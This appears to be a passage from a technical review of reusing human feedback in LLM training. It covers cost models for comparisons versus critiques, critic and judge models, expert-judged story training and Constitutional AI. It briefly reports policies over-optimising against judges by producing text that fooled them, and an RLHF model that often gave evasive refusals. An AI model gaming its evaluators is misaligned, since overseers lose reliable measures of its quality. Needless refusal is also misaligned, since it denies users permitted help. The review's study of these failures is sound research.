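Relabelling thus adds $\beta d \log k$. In units of $\beta d$, the second batch of labels adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

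Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a simulated labeller, which labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Improvements shrank after the third round, much as the formula would predict, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, worked badly. Policies that had over-optimised recovered poorly, even with a better reward model. The most reliable procedure was to restart from the original finetuned model in every round and fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

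That procedure clearly beat fitting to the newest comparisons alone, so old comparisons are still useful after the reward model built on them is no longer reliable. This weakens the objection to premise 1. Although developers do have to collect more labels, they can keep using the old ones.

Published schedules for refreshing a reward model vary widely. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) saw over-optimisation within a few hundred training steps when they left a model-based grader unchanged. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every step through self-supervision on the current policy's responses.

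*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared training a 9-billion-parameter model on labels collected all at once, in blocks of 25,600, or in batches of 64 with an update after each batch. Both ways of spreading out the labels beat collecting them all at once. The best version updated after every 64 labels and requested labels for the pairs of responses on which an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as training on 200,000 labels collected up front. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labeller, so the saving in labels could differ with real people.

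If the result holds for people, frequent relabelling reduces the total number of labels, because each label concerns mistakes the policy is making now. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since annotators have to be available throughout training.

The procedure also gives a figure for reuse. For each comparison, Asghari and colleagues generated 32 responses, scored all of them with the reward model and trained on up to eight. Counting the two that the labeller compared, that is a reuse of about 8, even with a reward model that constantly receives new labels. The maximum may be higher, since this is only the amount of reuse in their algorithm.

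### Prices

The price of a comparison depends heavily on who makes it and what they have to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and 10 seconds to five minutes of annotator time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared model-written legal work, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The paper values their time at $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms, which makes the median comparison worth about $4 or $32.

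The best-documented price for written feedback comes from Chen and colleagues, who paid $23 per annotated program. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average, though the fastest tenth took four minutes or less and the slowest tenth took 43 or more. The fee covered a critique and a hand-written repair, so the critique alone would have cost less. Comments on Reddit summaries were certainly cheaper. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their whole dataset and its human evaluations, or $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. That also paid for a comparison and an ideal summary for each post.

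At $23, a piece of written feedback is 230 times as expensive as the cheapest comparison, mostly because the feedback involved debugging a program and the comparison involved choosing between two chatbot answers. A fairer ratio comes from having the same people do both tasks on the same kind of output. In the summarisation study, that ratio was about three to one. The lawyers took about two and a half times as long to score one document against a rubric as to compare two, although a rubric score isn't quite a critique.

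*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found a far smaller gap. Annotators took 419 seconds to rank a pair of long answers based on a source document. Ranking the pair and also marking the passages they liked or disliked in both answers, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. The researchers explain that ranking already required careful reading and thinking, so writing down the reasons added little time. They didn't time people who criticised a single answer without ranking anything.

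The extra 36 seconds seem to have been worthwhile. The team had Llama 3.1 8B revise 277 answers according to the criticisms, then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. In human evaluations, this model scored 1612, compared with 1465 for one trained on the rankings and 1383 for the untrained model. Finetuning only on the revisions, which is closer to what ILF does, gave a score of 1377. With so few examples, the criticisms helped only when training also included the flawed answers as something to avoid.

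### Three schemes

A simple model shows how these figures combine. Let $c$ be the cost of a comparison and $w$ the cost of a written comment. Developers run $T$ rounds of training and supervise $n$ outputs in each. Whenever they collect labels for a reward model or a critic, they collect $M$ of them, and they collect comparisons $R$ times in all. The human cost of each scheme is:

- comparisons with periodic relabelling: $cMR$
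- human critiques in every round: $wnT$
- a critic trained once on human critiques: $wM$

The worked example makes the following assumptions:

- A comment takes 27 minutes and costs $23. This is too high, because Chen and colleagues' figures include the repair.
- A comparison takes a third of that, 9 minutes and $7.67. The ratio comes from the summarisation study, and nobody has checked it for code.
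- $M$ is 5,000, the size of the summarisation training set.
- There are four rounds of training, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, with new comparisons before each.
- The trained critic is as good as the people it learned from and never needs more critiques. This is the most doubtful assumption.
- All the schemes produce equally good models, and computing is free.

| Scheme | 5,000 outputs per round | 31,000 outputs per round |
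|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, relabelling every round | 3,000 hours, $153,000 | 3,000 hours, $153,000 |
| Human critiques every round | 9,000 hours, $460,000 | 55,800 hours, $2.85 million |
| Critic trained once | 2,250 hours, $115,000 | 2,250 hours, $115,000 |

The larger figure, 31,000, is the number of unlabelled prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Even for 5,000 outputs, one round of human critiques takes 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. If lawyers charged $1,000 an hour and the ratio were still three, a round of 5,000 comments would cost $480,000.

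Dividing the cost of human critiques by the cost of comparisons gives

$$\frac{w}{c} \times \frac{nT}{MR}$$

The left-hand factor is the cost of a comment relative to that of a comparison. The right-hand factor is the number of outputs that each comparison supervises, which is the reuse developers actually achieve. In the table, this reuse is 1 for the smaller job and 6.2 for the larger one, so human critiques cost 3 times as much as comparisons for the smaller job and about 19 times as much for the larger one.

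The critic takes more human effort than two rounds of comparisons but less than four. If it became unreliable as quickly as the reward model and needed 5,000 new critiques every round, it would take three times as much effort as comparisons, regardless of how many outputs it supervised.

### What a finetuned model keeps

The finetuned model applies what it learned from a comment to other prompts, including the test posts in the summarisation study, so Premise 2 isn't quite right that a comment is used up once the model has trained on the refinement. Chen and colleagues used only 122 pieces of feedback to improve a code model on programming tasks outside its training set. They accept that a new model or a new task calls for new feedback, but suggest that training on one dataset might also help with a similar one.

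The refinements are reusable too. The summarisation team finetuned GPT-3 on refinements of another model's summaries, and another developer could finetune a third model on the same 5,000 texts. They will become less useful as models improve, because a model that already writes better summaries has little to gain from imitating them.

Human effort has a lasting effect in ILF, but a policy trained with RLHF also keeps what it learned, and RLHF gives developers a reward model too. ILF leaves them with a model that writes better and a fixed set of texts, neither of which provides human judgement of the model's future mistakes.

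The cost model's formula gives a rough estimate of that advantage. If the reuse is 8, as in Google DeepMind's algorithm, and a critique takes three times as long as a comparison, human critiques need about 24 times as many hours per supervised output as comparisons do. If critiques take only 9% longer, they need about 9 times as many. I'd put the advantage at roughly 10 to 25 times for current methods, though the reuse figure comes from simulated labels.

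Annotation time per supervised output is also a crude measure, because a refinement shows the model a complete, better answer while a reward gives it only a number. In the summarisation study, which did measure quality, best-of-64 beat ILF with about a third of the annotation time but used far more compute per answer.

If a critic trained on human-written critiques could be reused for as long as a reward model, it would remove the part of the gap that comes from reuse. People would still have to write those critiques, at between 1.1 and 3 times the cost of comparisons.

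## Turning human feedback into a reusable critic or judge

A comment on one summary is little use for judging the next, but a model trained on thousands of comments can respond to summaries that nobody has read. Researchers have turned written feedback into critics that write new comments, judges that reason in words before giving a score, and prompts or rubrics that models use for grading.

Suppose people have commented on thousands of summaries of Reddit posts, and many of the comments, like the one about the flatmate's rent, point out that the summary omits the poster's question. If a new summary has the same flaw, a critic trained on those comments would write a comment pointing it out. A judge would note the omission and then give the summary a score of, say, 4 out of 10. A rubric would contain an instruction such as "take off three points if the summary omits the poster's question".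 Someone could write the rubric after reading a few dozen comments and paste it into a model's prompt without training anything.

Developers can use a critic in ILF without changing the method, because a refinement model can use the critic's comments in place of human ones. They can use a judge's score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the score can't guide a rewrite.

### Critics that write comments

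The simplest way to build a critic is to finetune a model on human critiques. Jin, Mehri and colleagues did this at Amazon with Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open 40-billion-parameter model, in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023). Annotators listed the good and bad points of each of 1,000 answers, then rewrote the answer accordingly. The model learned to produce both the critique and the rewrite. It then revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 test questions, and GPT-4 preferred the revisions 56.6% of the time, rising to 65.9% after five rounds of revision.

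The team also trained a version on the same answers and rewrites without the critiques. Human raters preferred the version with critiques in only 54.0% of comparisons on 486 prompts, which could be due to chance. The version without critiques beat a model trained on the rewrites alone 58.5% of the time. Having a first attempt to revise may therefore have mattered more than having a critique of it.

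A critic that imitates human comments gets no signal about whether its own comments help. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, added a second stage of training to supply one:

1. A small critic, T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, first learns to imitate existing critiques.
2. The critic then writes comments on new outputs from GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size.
3. GPT-3 revises each output in response to the comment. Its weights never change.
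4. A program compares the revision with a reference answer, and reinforcement learning makes comments that led to closer matches more likely.

They tried this on summarizing text, planning everyday tasks such as loading a dishwasher, and alphabetizing lists of words. The first two columns below give ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the comment | Summaries | Plans | Lists sorted correctly |
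|---|---|---|---|
| The same comment every time: "Improve the answer." | 50.9 | 15.5 | 65.9% |
| Critic that only imitates critiques | 50.7 | 18.5 | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 52.6 | 21.3 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 55.8 | 39.1 | 75.9% |

People wrote the reference critiques for summaries and plans, and a program generated the ones for lists. The critic trained with reinforcement learning closed about a third of the gap between the fixed comment and the reference critiques on summaries, a quarter on plans and almost none on lists.

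GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly before receiving any comments and only 38.9% after receiving the imitating critic's, which is a reason to be cautious about premise 4. The critic had learned from lists that a program had scrambled, but GPT-3 made different mistakes. A critic trained on human comments could fail in the same way once the model in training stops making the mistakes that people commented on. Reinforcement learning on GPT-3's outputs fixed most of the problem, but it required a reference answer for every training example. If people have to write those answers, the method replaces one kind of human effort with another.

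Neither project tested ILF with a trained critic. Jin and colleagues trained a model to revise answers, and Akyürek and colleagues left the model that wrote the answers unchanged. To test the 2023 argument, researchers would have to finetune a model on refinements made with the critic's comments and then repeat the process on the improved model's outputs.

### Storing only the verdict

Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, trained policies on stored feedback, though it came from GPT-4 rather than from people. The policies carried out instructions in a simulated kitchen, a simulated science laboratory and Google Street View, all described in text. GPT-4 read 20-step stretches of the policies' attempts and listed the steps that had helped. A 770-million-parameter model then learned to predict whether a step was helpful. From then on, this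 smaller model picked out the helpful steps in new attempts, and the policies learned to imitate them.

One round of this, in environments that neither model had trained on, raised the share of completed tasks from 62.6% to 74.6% in the kitchen, from 45.8% to 49.3% in the laboratory and from 57.5% to 62.8% in Street View. That round did not use GPT-4. The team also used the same amount of GPT-4 output, 100,000 tokens, to have GPT-4 choose actions for the policy to imitate. This lowered the share of completed tasks to 56.0% in the kitchen and 39.0% in the laboratory. The laboratory has a very large number of possible actions, and recognising a useful one is easier than proposing it.

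The small model learns to give a yes or no for each step, but not any reason GPT-4 might have had. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that wrote explanations, but it agreed with GPT-4 about one point less in all three environments. The explanations made the feedback easier for people to check but did not make it more accurate.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict is called a generative reward model. In the usual set-up, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), the model reads a prompt and two responses, explains which is better and ends with "A" or "B". Developers can turn this into a numerical score by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict:

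$$R(x, y_A) = \log \pi_\theta(t_A \mid x_{\text{input}})$$

Here $t_A$ is the token "A" and $x_{\text{input}}$ is everything in the model's context. Response A scores −0.1 if the model gives "A" a probability of 90%, and −2.3 if it gives "A" a probability of 10%. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid in which one model writes the reasoning and another reads it and outputs the score.

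Developers usually train these judges by reinforcement learning on human comparisons, with a reward for each correct verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' explanations with human critiques of the same responses. When the judges chose the correct response, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34%. Training on verdicts alone rewards flawed explanations as much as sound ones.

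Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judge a bonus when its verdict was correct and its main arguments matched those in the human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained another model to predict the bonus when there was no critique, and kept updating it as the judge changed. Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) Four model graders also compared policies trained with the two judges. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the bonus judge 52% of the time and the other policy 39% of the time, and the rest were ties.

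The gain in accuracy was smaller still when another team tried the method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found that it added 0.3 points to the average of a judge based on Qwen3-4B and took 0.2 points off one based on Gemma 3 12B. They suspected that too much information was lost in reducing a human critique to a single number, so they kept its contents. In their method, a large model converts each human critique into a list of key points. One small model learns to write such lists for new comparisons, and another checks the judge's explanation against them. If the explanation gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, it earns

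$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three points right, one missing and one misstated, $q$ is 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one.

Li and colleagues had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. Compared with training on verdicts alone, their method raised the Qwen judge's average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% and the Gemma judge's from 67.4% to 70.3%. When they applied it only to the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the Gemma judge scored 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone. Its entire gain therefore depended on extending the critiques to comparisons that had none, the kind of reuse premise 3 requires.

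Some of that benefit may have come from the large model, Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the key points and labelled the examples used to train the checker. Accuracy rose as the team increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, but Qwen3.7-Max's contribution also grew. Finetuning the Qwen judge directly to imitate the human critiques left it slightly less accurate than with no training (61.4% against 62.9%).

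### Updating a judge with an expert's comments

The experiments by Ye and Benton come closest to the situation described in the 2023 argument. They asked how to train a model when an expert can judge its outputs well but has time for only a few of them. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, learned to write 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. Stronger models stood in for the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging research plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output out of 100. The judge that supplied the rewards during training started as the same model as the policy.

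To measure the possible improvement, Ye and Benton first had the expert score every output. After about 100,000 outputs, the expert's average score had risen by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton then reported what share of this gain each method requiring less expert effort recovered. For example, a method that recovered 35% in the story setting raised the average score by about 14 points.

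The rubric version of their method works as follows, with the numbers from the story setting:

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model reads ten stories along with its own gradings and the judge's, and writes a rubric to bring the judge's scores closer to its own. It produces 20 such rubrics.
3. The researchers test each rubric on 800 stories that the expert has scored, and keep the three that agree best with the expert.
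4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the judge's scores under those three rubrics.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 4. If it has, the policy has over-optimised against the judge, and the process returns to step 1.

Step 3 measures agreement among stories written for the same prompt, because reinforcement learning depends on which of those stories the judge ranks above the others. Ye and Benton justify this with an approximation for the effect of one training step on the expert's average score:

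$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a story, $A_{\text{judge}}$ is how far the judge's score is above or below its average for that prompt, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the expert tends to like the stories that the judge ranks highly, the expression is positive and the policy should improve. In practice, the approximation overestimated improvement, often predicting gains while the expert's scores were falling.

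In the finetuning version, the judge trains on the expert's full gradings instead of receiving a rubric. The researchers collected new gradings at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps, because finetuned judges stayed reliable for longer.

| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading prompt, no other help | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
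| Finetuned, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Finetuned, most data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped the weaker model a lot but did not help Haiku, which recovered slightly more of the gain with the plain prompt. Even for stories, nearly all the improvement came before the first update. Once the policy had trained against the judge, later rubrics did not restore the judge's agreement with the expert. Each rubric drew on only ten gradings, and most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples in the story run went to choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Putting complete example gradings in the prompt mostly worked worse, although giving each story topic its own examples also recovered about 35% of the gain, with around 5,000 expert samples. Selecting the stories that were hardest for the judge made no difference.

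Finetuning the Qwen judge on a small number of gradings made it agree less with the expert than it had before training, so the researchers needed at least 3,000 gradings at the start. They then collected another 1,500 every 500 steps. Each step used 64 stories, so the first 3,000 gradings supervised 32,000 stories, or about 11 per grading. After the first update, each new grading supervised about 21 stories, although the judge also relied on the earlier gradings. These figures are somewhat higher than the reuse of about 8 per comparison that Google DeepMind's algorithm achieved, but the tasks and the simulated labellers were different.

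The finished judge also works on a fresh copy of the policy. Ye and Benton took judges from different points in the finetuning runs and used each to train Qwen3-8B again from the beginning. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain with no further updates, but a judge that had seen gradings only of the original model's stories did not. Feedback on an improved model's outputs therefore seems worth storing, since it can later replace several rounds of expert work.

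### Why the comments mattered

To test whether the critiques were necessary, Ye and Benton trained a Qwen judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded stories as in their largest finetuning run. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps of every update. Those steps use 12,800 stories, so the judge failed before it had scored as many stories as the 20,000 the expert scored in the first batch. With critiques included, the same number of gradings supported 800 steps, or 51,200 stories, before the first scheduled update.

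A bare score, like a choice between two summaries, gives no reason. The expert's scores for a single story also varied by 4 or 5 points from one grading to the next. A judge trained on these scores may therefore have relied on features that merely tend to accompany good writing. Ye and Benton's measurements fit this explanation. Each update brought the scores-only judge back into agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the agreement collapsed as the stories changed.

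They also trained a judge without the expert's scores. This judge graded stories with the expert's critique in its prompt, then learned to give the same grades without the critique, a form of self-distillation. It did as well as a judge that also saw the scores, and both recovered about 80% of the gain. A human expert using this method could write comments without giving scores.

One weakness of the comparison with the scores-only judge is that the judges differed in form as well as in training data. The scores-only judge output a number immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors. It trained smaller judges to agree with a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Policies over-optimised against judges that gave scores without reasoning,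 even at 14 billion parameters, and against judges that reasoned first but had learned only from the reference judge's scores. When the smaller judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, the policies' scores from the reference judge kept rising.

Liu and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference judge. On a fixed test, this judge scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge, slightly above the 89.3 of an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on written reasoning. Policies still over-optimised against the judge with rubrics, so a judge's accuracy on outputs collected in advance is a poor guide to how long policies can train against it before they over-optimise.

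*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the same thing with story-writing. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better writing models in seven of eight settings. None of these judges had learned from anyone's comments, so the result doesn't count against storing written feedback. It does suggest that reasoning has limited value when the judge has to invent it. However, the evidence that immediate answers train better models is thin. The reference judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from models trained with immediate answers in only 42 of 80 cases.

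Liu and colleagues' positive result needs a large qualification. When they read the outputs of their most successful policy, they found that its high scores came from text that fooled the judges, including the reference judge, rather than from better answers. The written reasoning had passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert model's scores, so a policy that learned to fool the expert would also have counted as an improvement in their experiments.

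They acknowledge their other limits. They studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, although results varied noticeably between random seeds. A model standing in for the expert is also likely to be more consistent than a person, and Haiku may learn another Anthropic model's judgement more easily than a human researcher's. The large differences, such as 200 steps against 800, will probably hold despite these problems, but the exact savings may not.

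It is also unclear how much human effort critiques would save. If an expert took three times as long to write a critique as to give a score, 20,000 critiques would take as long as 60,000 scores. The judge trained on critiques would still have supervised about a third more stories per hour of the expert's time. If critiques took only 9% longer, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of marked passages, it would have supervised nearly four times as many. But Ye and Benton didn't train a judge on comparisons, the labels that RLHF normally uses, so their results don't show whether critiques work better than comparisons for the same human effort.

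### A form of RLHF

Ye and Benton's method is RLHF with critiques instead of comparisons, and they describe it as iterated online RLHF. The methods of Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues are even closer to standard RLHF, since their judges learn from ordinary human comparisons and use the critiques as additional evidence about why people chose as they did.

The 2023 argument was that a store of written feedback would help ILF catch up with RLHF. But if developers turn that store into a judge, they drop the steps specific to ILF, in which a model rewrites the outputs and the policy imitates the improved text. Success with such a judge would show that comments are better labels than comparisons, which is a reason to change how developers collect data for RLHF rather than to replace it.

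A critic keeps more of ILF than a judge does, because the policy still learns from refinements based on comments. But the evidence for critics trained on human feedback is much weaker than the evidence for judges. The RL4F critic achieved a third or less of the possible gain from reference critiques, and in Jin and colleagues' experiment the critiques made little measurable difference. Both critics date from 2023, and they were small or trained on only 1,000 examples. Developers can now instead prompt a much stronger model to write the critiques, without training it on human comments.

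## Constitutional AI: critiques guided by written principles

A critic that works from a prompt still needs standards. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced a method of the same name that takes these standards from a short list of written principles called a constitution. They used it to train a chat model to handle harmful requests without any human labels identifying harmful answers.

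Constitutional AI has two stages, and only the first is feedback-based finetuning; the second is RLAIF. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the developers finetune on the rewritten versions, much as in ILF. The ILF paper cites Constitutional AI in support of premise 3, that a model could write the feedback. Constitutional AI also supports premise 4, that such feedback could be good enough to train on, but only to the extent that its results came from the first-stage critiques.

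### Stage one: criticise, revise, finetune

Bai and colleagues started with a model of up to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human comparisons of helpfulness alone. It tended to comply with harmful requests. Stage one used this model as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. One principle asks for ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
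3. A matching instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new answer, with a newly drawn principle each time, until it has written four critiques and four revisions.
5. The researchers finetune a pretrained model to give the revisions in response to the original prompts. The critiques are not in the training text.

In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for doing so. The model then critiques its response, noting that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It revises the response to advise against the hacking for those reasons.

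Constitutional AI used 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. With four revisions per prompt, that makes about 731,000 training examples. ILF would have needed a human comment for each. To keep the finetuned model useful, the researchers also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

Stage one puts all four revisions into the training data, whereas ILF uses a judge to pick the best of several refinements. The principles are also much less specific than the comments in ILF because they apply to every answer, so the model has to supply anything specific to one answer.

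Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. In the samples they read, the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores.

Crowdworkers then held conversations with pairs of finished models and chose the better response at each turn. They found the stage-one model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. Stage one used no human harmlessness labels, however, so the stage-one and RLHF models didn't take equal human effort to train.

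In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) found a practical drawback of training on a model's revisions without cleaning them. Zhang ran both stages on Llama 3-8B, using GPT-4o for the comparisons in stage two. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and scores for ordinary conversation fell by 9.8%. The final model also sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced this to stage one, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis.

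### Revising without a critique

In a section called "Are Critiques Necessary?", Bai and colleagues skipped the critique (step 2), asked the model for a revision directly, and scored the results with a reward model trained on human harmlessness comparisons. Critiques improved the revisions of small models. For large models, revisions scored about the same either way, though those with critiques scored very slightly higher.

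The researchers also found that many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives tips. The first critique correctly identifies this as advice for committing a crime, and the revision suggests food banks instead. The second critique describes that revision as perfect, but the procedure requires another rewrite, so the model changes a few words. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the procedure had randomly selected the principle about age-appropriate content. The model then removes the point that theft is illegal.

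Critiques, whether flawed or good, most likely had little effect because the revision instruction already contained the standard. A model told to remove anything dangerous or illegal from an answer about stealing doesn't need a critique to find the problem. But someone who asks for a better summary of the flatmate's post hasn't mentioned the missing request for advice, so a critique that points it out adds information. In stage one, the same model wrote the critique and the revision from nearly the same instructions, so the critique couldn't contain anything the model didn't already have access to. Writing it out might still have helped the model to reason, which would fit the finding that smaller models benefited more.

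This weakens Constitutional AI as evidence for premise 4. Finetuning on the revisions did make the model less harmful, so errors in the critiques didn't ruin the training data. But if revisions without critiques are about as good, the improvement came mostly from the principles and from what the model had already learned about harm.

The test doesn't refute premise 4 either. The researchers compared revisions but didn't report finetuning a model on the uncritiqued ones. They also warned that reward model scores become less reliable at the high end, where most of large models' revisions would fall. The prompts came from people trying to provoke obviously bad answers, and critiques may be more useful when a flaw is hard to spot. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that models could use critiques to improve their outputs.

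Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms. The transparency argument is hard to reconcile with their finding about the critiques' accuracy, since a critique that misdescribes what is wrong with an answer is doubtful evidence of why the model changed it.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested self-critique in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose tendency to refuse requests had been disabled. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and revised them, with no finetuning. The revised answers from two models based on Llama were much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

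Both of those models still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Disabling refusals made Qwen2.5 answer "no" almost every time someone asked whether an action was wrong, but it could usually pick the harmful option from a list. A model may therefore be able to choose correctly between answers when it can't write a useful critique of one, which is one reason to collect AI comparisons instead of critiques.

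More specific standards may also help. *Statutory AI* (2026) tested four rounds of critique and revision in the style of Bai and colleagues, without finetuning, against a method that revises answers to comply with legal norms. The constitutional method lowered the rate of unsafe answers by at least 42 percentage points and the legal one by at least 52, according to two model judges.

### Stage two: comparisons made by a model

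In stage two, the finetuned model from stage one writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the feedback model, reads both answers and one principle from a second set of 16, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and then answers A or B. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF, though Anthropic calls the reward model a preference model.

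The researchers had some reason to trust these choices. On 438 test comparisons they had written, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

A human label records only which answer won, but a model's label can also record how sure it was. Let $p$ be the probability the feedback model gives to A, after rescaling so that the probabilities of A and B sum to one. The reward model then minimises

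$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are its scores for the two answers and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a single pair, this is smallest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the feedback model assigns a 60% probability to response A being better, the reward model learns to score A 0.4 points higher than the other response. At 99%, the gap is 4.6 points. Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

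In one version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses. It usually picked a winner while reasoning, so the probabilities it then assigned were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave extreme responses. Bai and colleagues solved this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between two responses' scores to at most 0.4 points.

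Crowdworkers found the policy from stage two less harmful than the RLHF model, which was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness. The policy was only slightly less helpful, and it almost never gave evasive replies, whereas the RLHF model often refused to discuss a sensitive subject at all.

Part of that lead probably came from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who judged the finished models were told that, between two equally harmless answers, they should prefer one that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The RLHF model was trained on human comparisons collected before that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspected that those comparisons had rewarded evasion. This makes the result weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones. It does illustrate an advantage of a constitution, though, because Anthropic could change its standard by rewriting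 a few sentences, while RLHF would have required new human comparisons.

AI comparisons didn't prevent over-optimisation. Policies trained for too long gave harsh answers to people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance. One correctly told a user that no race is superior to another, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Using 16 principles instead of one also made the reward model more robust.

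Constitutional AI used human comparisons of helpfulness in both stages. In stage one, the model that wrote the critiques and revisions had already been trained on them. In stage two, the reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so people supplied more than two-fifths of its training data. Constitutional AI therefore doesn't meet the strictest standard for replacing RLHF, which allows no human comparisons anywhere in the pipeline. Bai and colleagues expected that starting from a pretrained model and prompting it extensively could remove the need for these comparisons, but they didn't try it.

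### AI comparisons against human ones

Bai and colleagues' experiments couldn't show how AI labels compare with human labels with everything else equal, because the RLHF model differed in its instructions and starting point. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing datasets of human comparisons and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same kinds of pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. The policies were versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family.

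Models can favour an answer because of its position, so PaLM 2 L labelled each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the team averaged the results. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%.

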